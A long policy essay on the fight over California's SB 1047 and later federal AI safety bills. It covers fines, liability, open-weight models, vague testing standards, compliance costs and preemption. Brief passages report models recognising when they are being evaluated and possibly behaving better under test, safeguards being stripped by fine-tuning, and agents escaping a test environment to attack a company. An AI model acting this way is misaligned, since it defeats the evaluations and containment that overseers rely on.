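The Chamber coalition objected to the April draft's fines in a letter of 8 May, published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). Those fines were 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. By July the percentages applied only to the cost of computing power. A developer that spent $100 million on compute could therefore have owed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and one that spent $1 billion could have owed ten times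 as much.

The final text did not specify how to count violations, and it capped total penalties for auditors and computing providers but not for developers. If a court had treated five failures as five separate violations, and each had caused harm, the developer that spent $100 million on compute could have owed $10 million plus four times $30 million, or $130 million. That reading seems unlikely, but a cautious lawyer would have mentioned it.

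The damages could have been far larger. The bill's threshold for a critical harm from a cyberattack was $500 million, 50 times the first fine. If an attack killed 100 people and a court valued each death at $10 million, damages would come to $1 billion. The Attorney General could also have sought punitive damages under the section of the Civil Code that already allows them for malice, oppression or fraud.

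How much of this belongs in L depends on what the developer would have owed anyway. Suppose a developer with $100 million of compute commits a violation that enables a $500 million cyberattack. If ordinary negligence law would already make it pay for the damage, the bill adds only the $10 million fine. If the developer would otherwise have escaped liability because a criminal carried out the attack, or because the losses were purely financial, the bill adds $510 million. With a one in fifty chance of losing in court, the expected cost is $200,000 in the first case and $10.2 million in the second. So the expected cost differs about fiftyfold depending on whether Wiener or Andreessen Horowitz was right about existing tort law.

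This is awkward for the companies' argument. The more liability the bill would have added, the more harm a careless developer could cause under existing law without paying for it. If SB 1047 would have exposed developers to enormous new damages, then at present the victims of a catastrophe would have to bear most of the loss themselves.

Andreessen Horowitz responded that the law should go after the attacker, and pointed out that federal statutes already make it a crime to use weapons of mass destruction, make bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks. In the May letter, the Chamber coalition likewise wrote that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". Few people would disagree that the attacker deserves most of the blame, but an attacker can rarely pay $500 million, may be dead or abroad, and doesn't decide how carefully to test the model. Tort law often holds a careless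 company responsible along with the criminal for these reasons.

### Why developers of open models objected most

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own computers and change it. In 2024 the best-known examples were Meta's Llama models. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use a model, block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Meta can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

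A user can also remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with things like bomb-making, but someone else can undo this with a modest amount of further training. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an analysis from July 2024, argued that this could worry Meta's lawyers because the bill's duties extended to modified copies. The safest way to comply might have been not to publish the model. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model at the time, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold, so the concern was about its successors.

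Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with similar concerns. They said that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that open developers could not control their users without seriously harming users' privacy (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024). Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also complained of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training", in a comment in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had founded, asked the legislature to limit developers' obligations to situations they could control.

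The legislature did part of this. Andreessen Horowitz had argued, against Wiener, that the July draft required a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model, including copies it no longer controlled. The draft's wording supported the firm's reading, and the final definition of a shutdown added the words "controlled by a developer". Consumer Watchdog described the August amendments as leaving the original developer responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million.

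The final wording did not quite match that description. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, left out the cheap modifications people were worried about. This looks like a drafting slip, and it might not have mattered much, because the SSP still had to describe how the developer tested for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. In the Chamber coalition's example, where a stranger fine-tunes a model on weapons data, the original developer would have had to consider that possibility before release and take reasonable care over it.

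This duty was the same for everybody, but it burdened open developers more. A company that runs its model on its own servers can count its filters and monitoring as safeguards. An open developer has to assume that attackers will remove every safeguard they can, so it has to test the model with few or none in place. If the model turns out to be dangerous without them, the open developer has no other protection to rely on and can't recall the model once it is released.

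Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the models are. Understanding AI compared them to trucks, which people have filled with fertilizer and used as bombs. Requiring truck makers to certify against this might end truck-making. The article also said it was hard to predict whether Meta could defend itself under the "reasonable assurance" draft by pointing to a model's benefits, such as helping companies find weaknesses in their own systems. Meta would have had a better chance under "reasonable care", since negligence law usually weighs an activity's usefulness against its risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, replied to the article that if SB 1047 stopped a release, that was a sign that somebody should have stopped it.

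Meta's position is harder to reconcile with its earlier promise. It was one of the 16 companies that agreed in Seoul, a month before Sherman's letter, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. If a model could help people commit mass murder, and Meta could not prevent that use after publishing it, the promise already ruled out publishing it. Meta could reply, without contradicting its promise, that it did not expect its models to be that dangerous and that it trusted its own judgement more than a court's.

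## The objection that the standards were too vague

Meta also gave a reason for not wanting a court to judge its tests. Rob Sherman wrote in his June letter that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner. He added that companies and governments were still working out which benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring method) to use. In the expression D + q × L + V, this objection is about q, the chance that a court finds a developer's practice inadequate. Even a careful developer can't do much to lower q if nobody can tell it what an adequate test looks like.

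### What the critics thought was missing

The objection carried most weight when it came from Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that developers had no standardised evaluations that would let them confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, and objected that the bill required firms to follow guidance that nobody had written yet.

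The August amendments did not change Lofgren's mind. She and Eshoo, another California Democrat, told the Speaker of the State Assembly that the bill had gained flexibility and clarity, but that AI safety was still an "unsolved technical challenge" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, likewise told Newsom in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill wrongly assumed that standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse.

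A statement from Wiener's office gave this objection some support. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, on the day that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, launched a consortium to develop AI measurements and evaluations. His office said the bill would help to codify "those best practices", which the consortium had not yet had time to write.

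Other critics complained about the bill's wording, which, unlike a missing test, a legislature can fix. In the Chamber coalition's letter of 8 May, business groups asked what a "reasonable margin for safety" was and how close a model could come to having a dangerous capability before it counted. The June amendments removed both phrases. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Fortune in July that nobody wanted a small unelected board "implementing vague safety standards on a whim".

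The final text still had some vague wording. It gave no number for "mass casualties", and its list of critical harms ended with other grave harms of "comparable severity". The California Chamber of Commerce coalition claimed the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. That is an exaggeration, since hardly any phishing campaign would do enough damage to qualify.

### A biological-weapons test with an awkward result

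A hypothetical example shows what a developer would have had to judge. A developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. It recruits 60 people with no laboratory training and gives them a day to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the model with its refusals switched off. Biologists who don't know who wrote each plan score it out of 100, and they think a plan needs about 80 to have a realistic chance of working.

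The internet group averages 20 and the model group averages 35. Nobody reaches 80.

The model seems to have helped, but it is hard to say how much. If marks within each group typically vary by about 20 points, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 5 points. The true effect on people like these could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. The developer also has to work out what the points mean outside the test, because a real attacker would have to produce a virus rather than just a written plan, and would have months instead of a day.

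The test result is compatible with levels of added risk that lead to opposite conclusions under Learned Hand's rule of thumb for negligence, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a filter costs $5 million and would remove all of the added risk, and each death counts as $10 million. If releasing the model without the filter raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a year and the filter looks excessive. If the chance rises by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and a developer that leaves the filter out is probably negligent.

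*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, illustrates a more exact target. A developer would have to argue that its system had less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That is a hundred times stricter than the smaller of the two risks in the example. The paper also says that the methods for making such an argument are at an early stage, and nobody has a reliable way to convert a score of 35 into a probability.

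### The same result under the two legal standards

Under the June draft, the developer's SSP had to identify specific tests that "would be sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The draft specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", as the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows. So before training began, the developer would have had to claim that its novice test would be sufficient. After the test, it would have had to decide whether a 15-point gain left it reasonably assured. Lofgren's objection is strong here, because an honest developer can't name a sufficient test if none exists.

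The final text was easier to meet. The SSP had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The developer no longer had to claim that the test was sufficient, only that a careful company would have run a similar one and taken the result seriously. With a 15-point gain, reasonable care might mean repeating the test with more people, asking outside biologists about its weakest parts, and installing the filter if the risk remained unclear.

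The Chamber coalition asked whether a release could ever be reasonable. It could, because reasonable care does not mean eliminating all risk. The bill left the courts to decide how much remaining risk is too much, a harder question that the coalition did not ask.

The exclusion for public information could have made the worked case even harder. Before the June hearing, the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, which is roughly what the novice test measures. The committee thought this wording too broad, because the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could point out that a person could have picked up a knife. It replaced the wording with an exclusion for harms caused by information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, and called this solution "imperfect".

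Suppose everything the model told the novices was already online, but they would never have found it, put it in order or noticed their mistakes. The final text refers to what "an ordinary person" could reasonably find, which probably helps the state. But a developer could argue that its model had only summarised public sources, and no court had considered the phrase.

### The replies

Supporters' simplest reply was that the bill imposed no outside test. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed the bill, wrote in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that "Companies get to write their own protocols", and they would have had much discretion over the evaluations. This answers Sherman's phrase if he meant that the state would set companies an impossible test. It does less to address the fear behind the phrase, because a company that writes its own test still doesn't know how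 a court will judge it.

Wiener answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (11 August 2024). He cited the Seoul commitments and NIST's July draft on managing misuse risks as evidence against the idea that the standards did not exist, though he conceded that NIST had issued nothing final. The draft is decent evidence, but the Seoul commitments are weak evidence because the companies promised there to work out how to measure their risks, which suggests that they had not finished doing so.

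He had a stronger case about what the bill did with the guidance. Lofgren had written that firms would have to "adhere" to it. The version in print before the June hearing did require developers to implement all relevant guidance, including industry best practices, but the committee's amendments changed this to a duty to "consider" the guidance, and the final text kept that word. Even so, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) listed adherence to NIST standards as an element of reasonable care, so Lofgren was not the only one to read the bill that way.

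Courts have long applied reasonable care to new technology without waiting for an official standard. In 1932 Learned Hand decided a case about two tugboats whose barges had sunk in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed a forecast of the bad weather. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because radios were cheap and plainly useful. A developer's lawyer would be reassured that a court can manage without a rulebook, but alarmed that a company can do what everyone else in its industry does and still lose. The comparison is imperfect, since everyone in 1932 knew that radios worked, while experts could disagree about the novice test.

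A fixed technical standard would have avoided some of this, but industry groups would probably have called it rigid. In the May letter, the Chamber coalition complained that the bill's computing threshold, one of its few exact numbers, would be obsolete within a year. Wiener told Lofgren that he had deliberately avoided "a rigid set of requirements" so that the bill could keep up with the field. The history of other industries partly supports his choice. Buhl and colleagues recount that regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport relied on specific design rules until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to argue that companies were following the rules without thinking hard about whether their systems were safe. Many of those industries moved to "safety cases", in which the company must argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. But critics say that safety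 cases are so hard to write and review that they give false comfort.

The trade groups' position was consistent. They wanted NIST to finish its work first, and thought the state could then consider tying SSPs to the result. Wiener replied that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never pass anything. That was an exaggeration, because NIST might have finished in a year or two. A 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a better argument, that if AI abilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave people unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

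### What the companies' own assurances were worth

If the tests were too immature to write into law, it is unclear why anyone should have been reassured when a company ran the same tests and announced that its model was safe.

Meta is the clearest example. On 23 July 2024, four weeks after Sherman's letter, it released Llama 3.1 for anyone to download. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes a study similar to the hypothetical one. Pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the web and others with the model as well. Meta's researchers found no significant improvement from using the model and concluded that releasing it carried a low risk of helping such attacks. Meta had told lawmakers in June that no benchmarks existed for this kind of testing, but in July it relied partly on its own test of this kind to justify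 a release it could not undo.

These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Sherman was talking about agreed benchmarks, and a company can design a sensible study without them. But SB 1047 also let the company design the study.

The companies' best answer is that an immature test can inform a decision without being reliable enough to justify a penalty. A doctor might order a scan because of a blood test that is wrong a third of the time. She is right to use the test, since it is the best evidence she has that day, but it would be absurd to fine her based on its result. A developer can likewise decide to add a filter because of a 15-point gain without knowing exactly what the gain means, but a court should know a good deal more before punishing the developer.

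This is a good argument against a law that sets a pass mark for safety tests. It is weaker against the final text, which would have let the state collect fines only after harm or an imminent threat. A court would have considered what a careful developer could have done with the tests available, and the company could have cited the weakness of those tests in its defence.

The answer also limits what a company can tell the public. Weak tests are particularly poor at showing that a model is safe. If the model's true effect were 10 points, the hypothetical study would detect it only about half the time. Otherwise, the developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" about a model that does help novices. A company that thinks such results are too uncertain to put before a judge should acknowledge the same uncertainty in its announcements.

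This criticism does not apply to Lofgren, because she had given no assurances about anyone's model. She and Eshoo instead wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. They also welcomed the bill's new public reporting requirements. This fits their distrust of the tests, since publication would at least let outsiders see how weak the tests were.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

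Since then, developers have run more tests, but some of the results have become harder to trust, partly because models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit.

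This matters most for tests of how a model behaves, since a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with a real user. It matters less for a study like the novice test, because people's scores depend on how much the model helps them. But a model could still hold back help that it would give elsewhere.

Some tests have also become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on the company's cyberattack evaluations that they could no longer track progress. Such a test can still show that a model needs safeguards, but not how much more dangerous the next model is. Biological tests have been inconclusive even before reaching that point. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

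Official guidance has improved more steadily. NIST published a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025 and, a year later, a draft on running automated benchmark tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers evaluating severe risks. A judge applying "reasonable care" now would have far more to consult than Lofgren did in August 2024. But none of these documents gives a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so the developer with the 15-point result would still have to decide that itself.

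## Compliance cost and the call for federal rules

A company can accept that testing its models is sensible, and that its own tests would stand up in court, and still oppose a state law that requires them. It might argue that proving its good conduct to the state costs too much, or that the federal government should set the rules instead. Opponents of SB 1047 made both arguments, often in the same letter.

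### What the paperwork might have cost

For a developer that already tested its models, the added cost D came from the yearly audit, the yearly review of its safety and security protocol (SSP), the signed compliance statement and the test records. The developer also had to keep the full SSP while the model was on offer and for five years afterward. Lawyers, auditors and compliance staff do most of this work, and researchers spend some hours explaining what they did.

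For a $100 million model, Calvin's single-digit percentage is $1 million to $9 million, and the paperwork would have been only part of that.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, has published a much larger figure for state AI laws in general. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI, on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and does not help estimate what an audit costs.

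California's consumer privacy law gives a rough idea of what compliance might cost. A 2019 economic assessment for the state's Attorney General estimated the initial cost at up to $55 billion across all businesses, and assumed about $2 million for a company with more than 500 employees. Auditing a frontier model is probably harder than auditing a customer database, and fewer people know how to do it. But even $10 million a year would be 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

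Much of D is also fixed. If the audit, legal advice and record-keeping cost $3 million a year, that is 3 percent of a $100 million training run and 0.3 percent of a $1 billion one. The cost objection is therefore weakest when the largest companies make it about themselves, which may be why they often made it on behalf of smaller companies. Anthropic, which SB 1047 would have covered, judged in August 2024 that complying was feasible for companies like itself.

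Anthropic already had a safety framework and staff to run it, though, so its judgement is weak evidence about a developer that had neither. Such a developer would have had more to build, but if it had signed the Seoul commitments, as Meta had, most of the extra cost came from work it had already promised to do.

### Whether startups would have paid

In a letter to Wiener of 6 August 2024, Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, granted that the bill would have reached only a handful of companies at the time, but worried about the ones that might join them. Engine thought the threat of liability sent a "clear signal against model development", so ambitious startups would do something else or develop their models outside California. Part of the letter seems to have been out of date, since it objected to a pre-training safety determination that the bill had dropped in June.

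Engine also argued that the bill's thresholds would become outdated as computing gets cheaper. That is true, but under the final text, cheaper computing would mostly have helped small companies. If a training run just over the computing threshold costs $110 million this year and the price of computing halves, the same run costs $55 million and falls below the bill's $100 million floor, which the state had no power to lower.

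The only startups the bill would have reached were those that had raised enough money to spend $100 million on a single model, and a company with that much money can afford an auditor. But a company planning a $98 million run would have had a reason not to spend $102 million, because crossing $100 million would have brought the audit, the yearly statement and the threat of fines. Some companies would probably have stayed just below the threshold.

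Startups more often adapt a model that someone else has trained. A company that spent $200,000 adapting one of Meta's Llama models would have been far below the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so it would have had no obligations under the bill.

The remaining concern is the indirect burden on small businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI, and feared that the bill would deter them from building on open models. Higher prices would probably not have been the problem, because if complying cost $9 million and the model earned $300 million over its life, the developer could have recovered the whole cost by charging 3 percent more. Small businesses would have suffered much more if Meta had stopped publishing its models. But its reason would have been liability for what strangers did with them, so this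 version of the startup argument is only as strong as the liability objection.

A newer version of the compliance-cost argument, made in September 2026 by the conservative opinion newsletter amuseonx, is that if only three firms can do the audits and each appointment takes nine months, the queue will keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. This is a serious objection to any law that makes a developer wait for an auditor's approval before release. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have required that wait, but the final text would have let a developer release its model while the auditors were still working.

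### The case for leaving it to federal agencies

OpenAI's letter of August 2024 was based on the idea that assessing some risks takes knowledge a state doesn't have. Judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, for example, requires knowing which details are secret, and California officials can't look that up. Kwon wanted the Department of Commerce, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies to handle these risks. He would leave the states issues such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centers and power plants.

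This argument would be strong if SB 1047 had created a state testing laboratory, but the bill would have left testing to the developer, with federal help if it wanted. California would have checked that the developer had a plan and followed it. The argument is stronger against the Attorney General's role after a disaster, when the state would have had to persuade a court that the risk had been unreasonable. But states regularly sue over complicated products and hire experts to explain them.

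Kwon also argued against a "patchwork of state laws". In 2024 there was no patchwork on catastrophic risk, because SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind, so he was worried about what other states might do next. How much a patchwork costs depends on whether the laws conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, who said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it.

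Duties to report and publish rarely clash like that. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident in one state and 15 days in another can report within 72 hours and satisfy both. Legislators have also copied one another. A 2026 bill in Utah, HB 286, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

For bans on release, the argument for federal rules is stronger than Kwon made it sound. A company can't easily publish a model's weights in only 49 states. If a California court had found a model too risky to release, it would in effect have decided for the whole country, including people who can't vote in California. Anyone who objects to that has a reason to prefer that Congress set the rules, even if no other state ever passes a law.

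Wiener answered that Congress would not act. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, written to Representative Zoe Lofgren ten days before OpenAI's letter, he wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". California had acted instead on privacy, social media and net neutrality. In his reply to OpenAI, he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said that by the company's reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law.

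The privacy comparison is a good argument against waiting for federal rules. It is also some evidence against the claim that AI companies would leave, since Wiener told Lofgren that people had predicted the same thing about the privacy law and been wrong. It is less relevant to national security, because nobody thought intelligence agencies should be in charge of customer databases.

Kwon wrote that members of Congress had presented a series of bills to regulate frontier models, and gave as examples three that OpenAI had endorsed. He described the first as giving congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the second as widening access to research resources, and the third as funding AI education. None of these would have required OpenAI to test anything. OpenAI might have supported a federal version of SB 1047, but in August 2024 it didn't name one.

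### OpenAI's proposal to California in 2025

A year later, while the legislature was considering Wiener's narrower SB 53, OpenAI made its preference more specific. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, noted that the company had just announced it would sign the European code and was already working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models for national security risks.

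The European option had some substance, because the code explains how to meet duties that European regulators can enforce. The federal option had much less, because no federal law required developers to make agreements with CAISI or specified what those agreements had to contain. A company could have replaced a state's legal duties with a promise to cooperate with an agency that had no power to punish it.

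Lehane's wording was also generous to developers. A developer would count as compliant when it signed, and he did not say what would happen if it then ignored what it had signed. OpenAI may have meant something more careful, and a legislature could have added a sentence making compliance depend on following the agreement.

Lehane's letter is hard to reconcile with Kwon's. In 2024 OpenAI said that weapons risks were a matter for US national security agencies, and in 2025 it offered a European code as a substitute for Californian rules on some of the same risks. Both letters reflect a wish to comply with only one set of rules, which is reasonable for a company. But Lehane also wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, the Californian rules should have added little cost. He still warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring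 to the California environmental review law that builders blame for long delays.

### Overriding state laws before writing a federal one

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can replace state laws with a federal rule, or it can forbid states to regulate without setting a rule of its own. People who say that AI safety belongs at the federal level usually describe replacement, but the earliest attempts at preemption came closer to blocking state laws without replacing them.

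In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to block state laws, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

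The order could not itself cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". But the administration could sue, withhold money and lobby. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, was "an unfixable bill". A Utah House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

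The administration's conduct undercuts the claim that federal agencies were ready to take over the subject, though it isn't evidence of what OpenAI or Google wanted. In 2024 Kwon could point to a White House that had collected safety commitments and issued an executive order on AI safety. By 2026 a company that told a state to leave catastrophic risk to Washington was deferring to an administration that preferred what its legislative framework called a "minimally burdensome national standard".

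### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill with real duties arrived in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A group of 203 state lawmakers, including Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, wrote to oppose the ban. Fiefia has said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The sponsors narrowed the preemption, and on 23 July they introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

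The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in three years | A published safety framework that it must follow; a yearly independent audit |
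| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending | Continuous assessment by a verifier with a federal licence |

These thresholds answer most of the startup objection. A company could spend $300 million training a model and still be exempt from the audit if it had spent less than $1 billion in total. The bill counts spending on security and evaluation towards that total, so a careful company would reach the threshold slightly sooner than a careless one, but this hardly matters when the thresholds are so high.

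In other ways the bill is tougher than SB 1047. Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a large developer that went a year without its audit could owe $365 million, even if no one was hurt. Under the final text of SB 1047, the state could not have fined a developer for that without harm or an imminent threat. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to challenge the order afterwards. In exchange, Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the section's targets.

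This is close to what opponents of SB 1047 who wanted federal rules instead had asked for: one national rulebook, federal experts in charge, and small companies mostly left alone. That makes it a fair test of their objection, although a company could consistently want a federal version of SB 1047 and still oppose letting a cabinet secretary shut down its models.

In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act collected praise from nine organisations, none of which trains frontier models. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode AI, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction". The Foundation for American Innovation, where Jon Askonas had criticized SB 1047, said the bill got the balance right. Frontier developers may not have been asked, or may have been waiting to see the amendments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy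 group, was more critical, writing in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

OpenAI did move in the bill's direction. In September the Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to amuseonx, and Lehane called for a federal framework aimed at "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, as saying that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits.

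OpenAI's support for federal audits counts in its favor, since a company that had called for federal rules only to avoid regulation would have had little reason to back such audits. But by September OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and some kind of law looked much more likely. A company that expected regulation and wanted the version it could most easily accept would also back a federal bill that overrides state laws.

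### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been the large developer most willing to accept a state law, so its federal proposal surprised some of its allies. On 16 October 2026 the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and undergo regular outside evaluation. The draft follows a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion.

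Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Only the Department of Commerce could seek the block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

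Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* noted. That position leaves room for a strong federal law to preempt state laws, so the dispute is over whether the draft is strong enough.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave regulators almost no power to write rules and made emergency orders harder to get. He liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. He was less impressed that auditors would not need a government licence, because they would then compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier law, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework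 and in places weaker than existing state law, for example on models that developers use only internally.

Calvin was angrier, arguing that the draft would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model while setting an "absurdly high bar" for the federal government to do so, leaving the country less protected than under existing law. If he has read the text correctly, Anthropic was proposing to remove a power much like one it had been willing to accept in 2024, when SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General ask a court for an order.

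thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, collected most of these reactions. Mowshowitz wanted stricter rules himself and wrote before he had read the bill in full, so his selection leans one way. He concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it valued enforcement against everyone. There is a more sympathetic explanation, which Bullock raised. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company with that history might want a judge between itself and the Secretary of Commerce even if it took catastrophic risk entirely seriously. That is a good reason to require a court order, but it doesn't explain why state courts should lose their powers too.

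### Where the bills stood in December 2026

On 5 November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's draft as early and private. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on the FRONTIER Act, but the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. The current bill, H.R. 9925, lapses when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

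According to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, the main change was to "floor preemption". Under floor preemption, federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were three days, a state's one-day deadline would stand, but a 15-day deadline would not. Trahan had not yet published the full text.

A federal floor would give Kwon the federal expertise he asked for in 2024, but companies still wouldn't have a single rulebook, because any state could add to it. Schruers said on 1 December that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that a harmonised national approach was what mattered. If companies accept a floor anyway, they will have shown that they cared mainly about who judges the risks. Companies that reject it may be objecting to fifty sets of rules or to strict rules, and the rejection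 alone won't show which.

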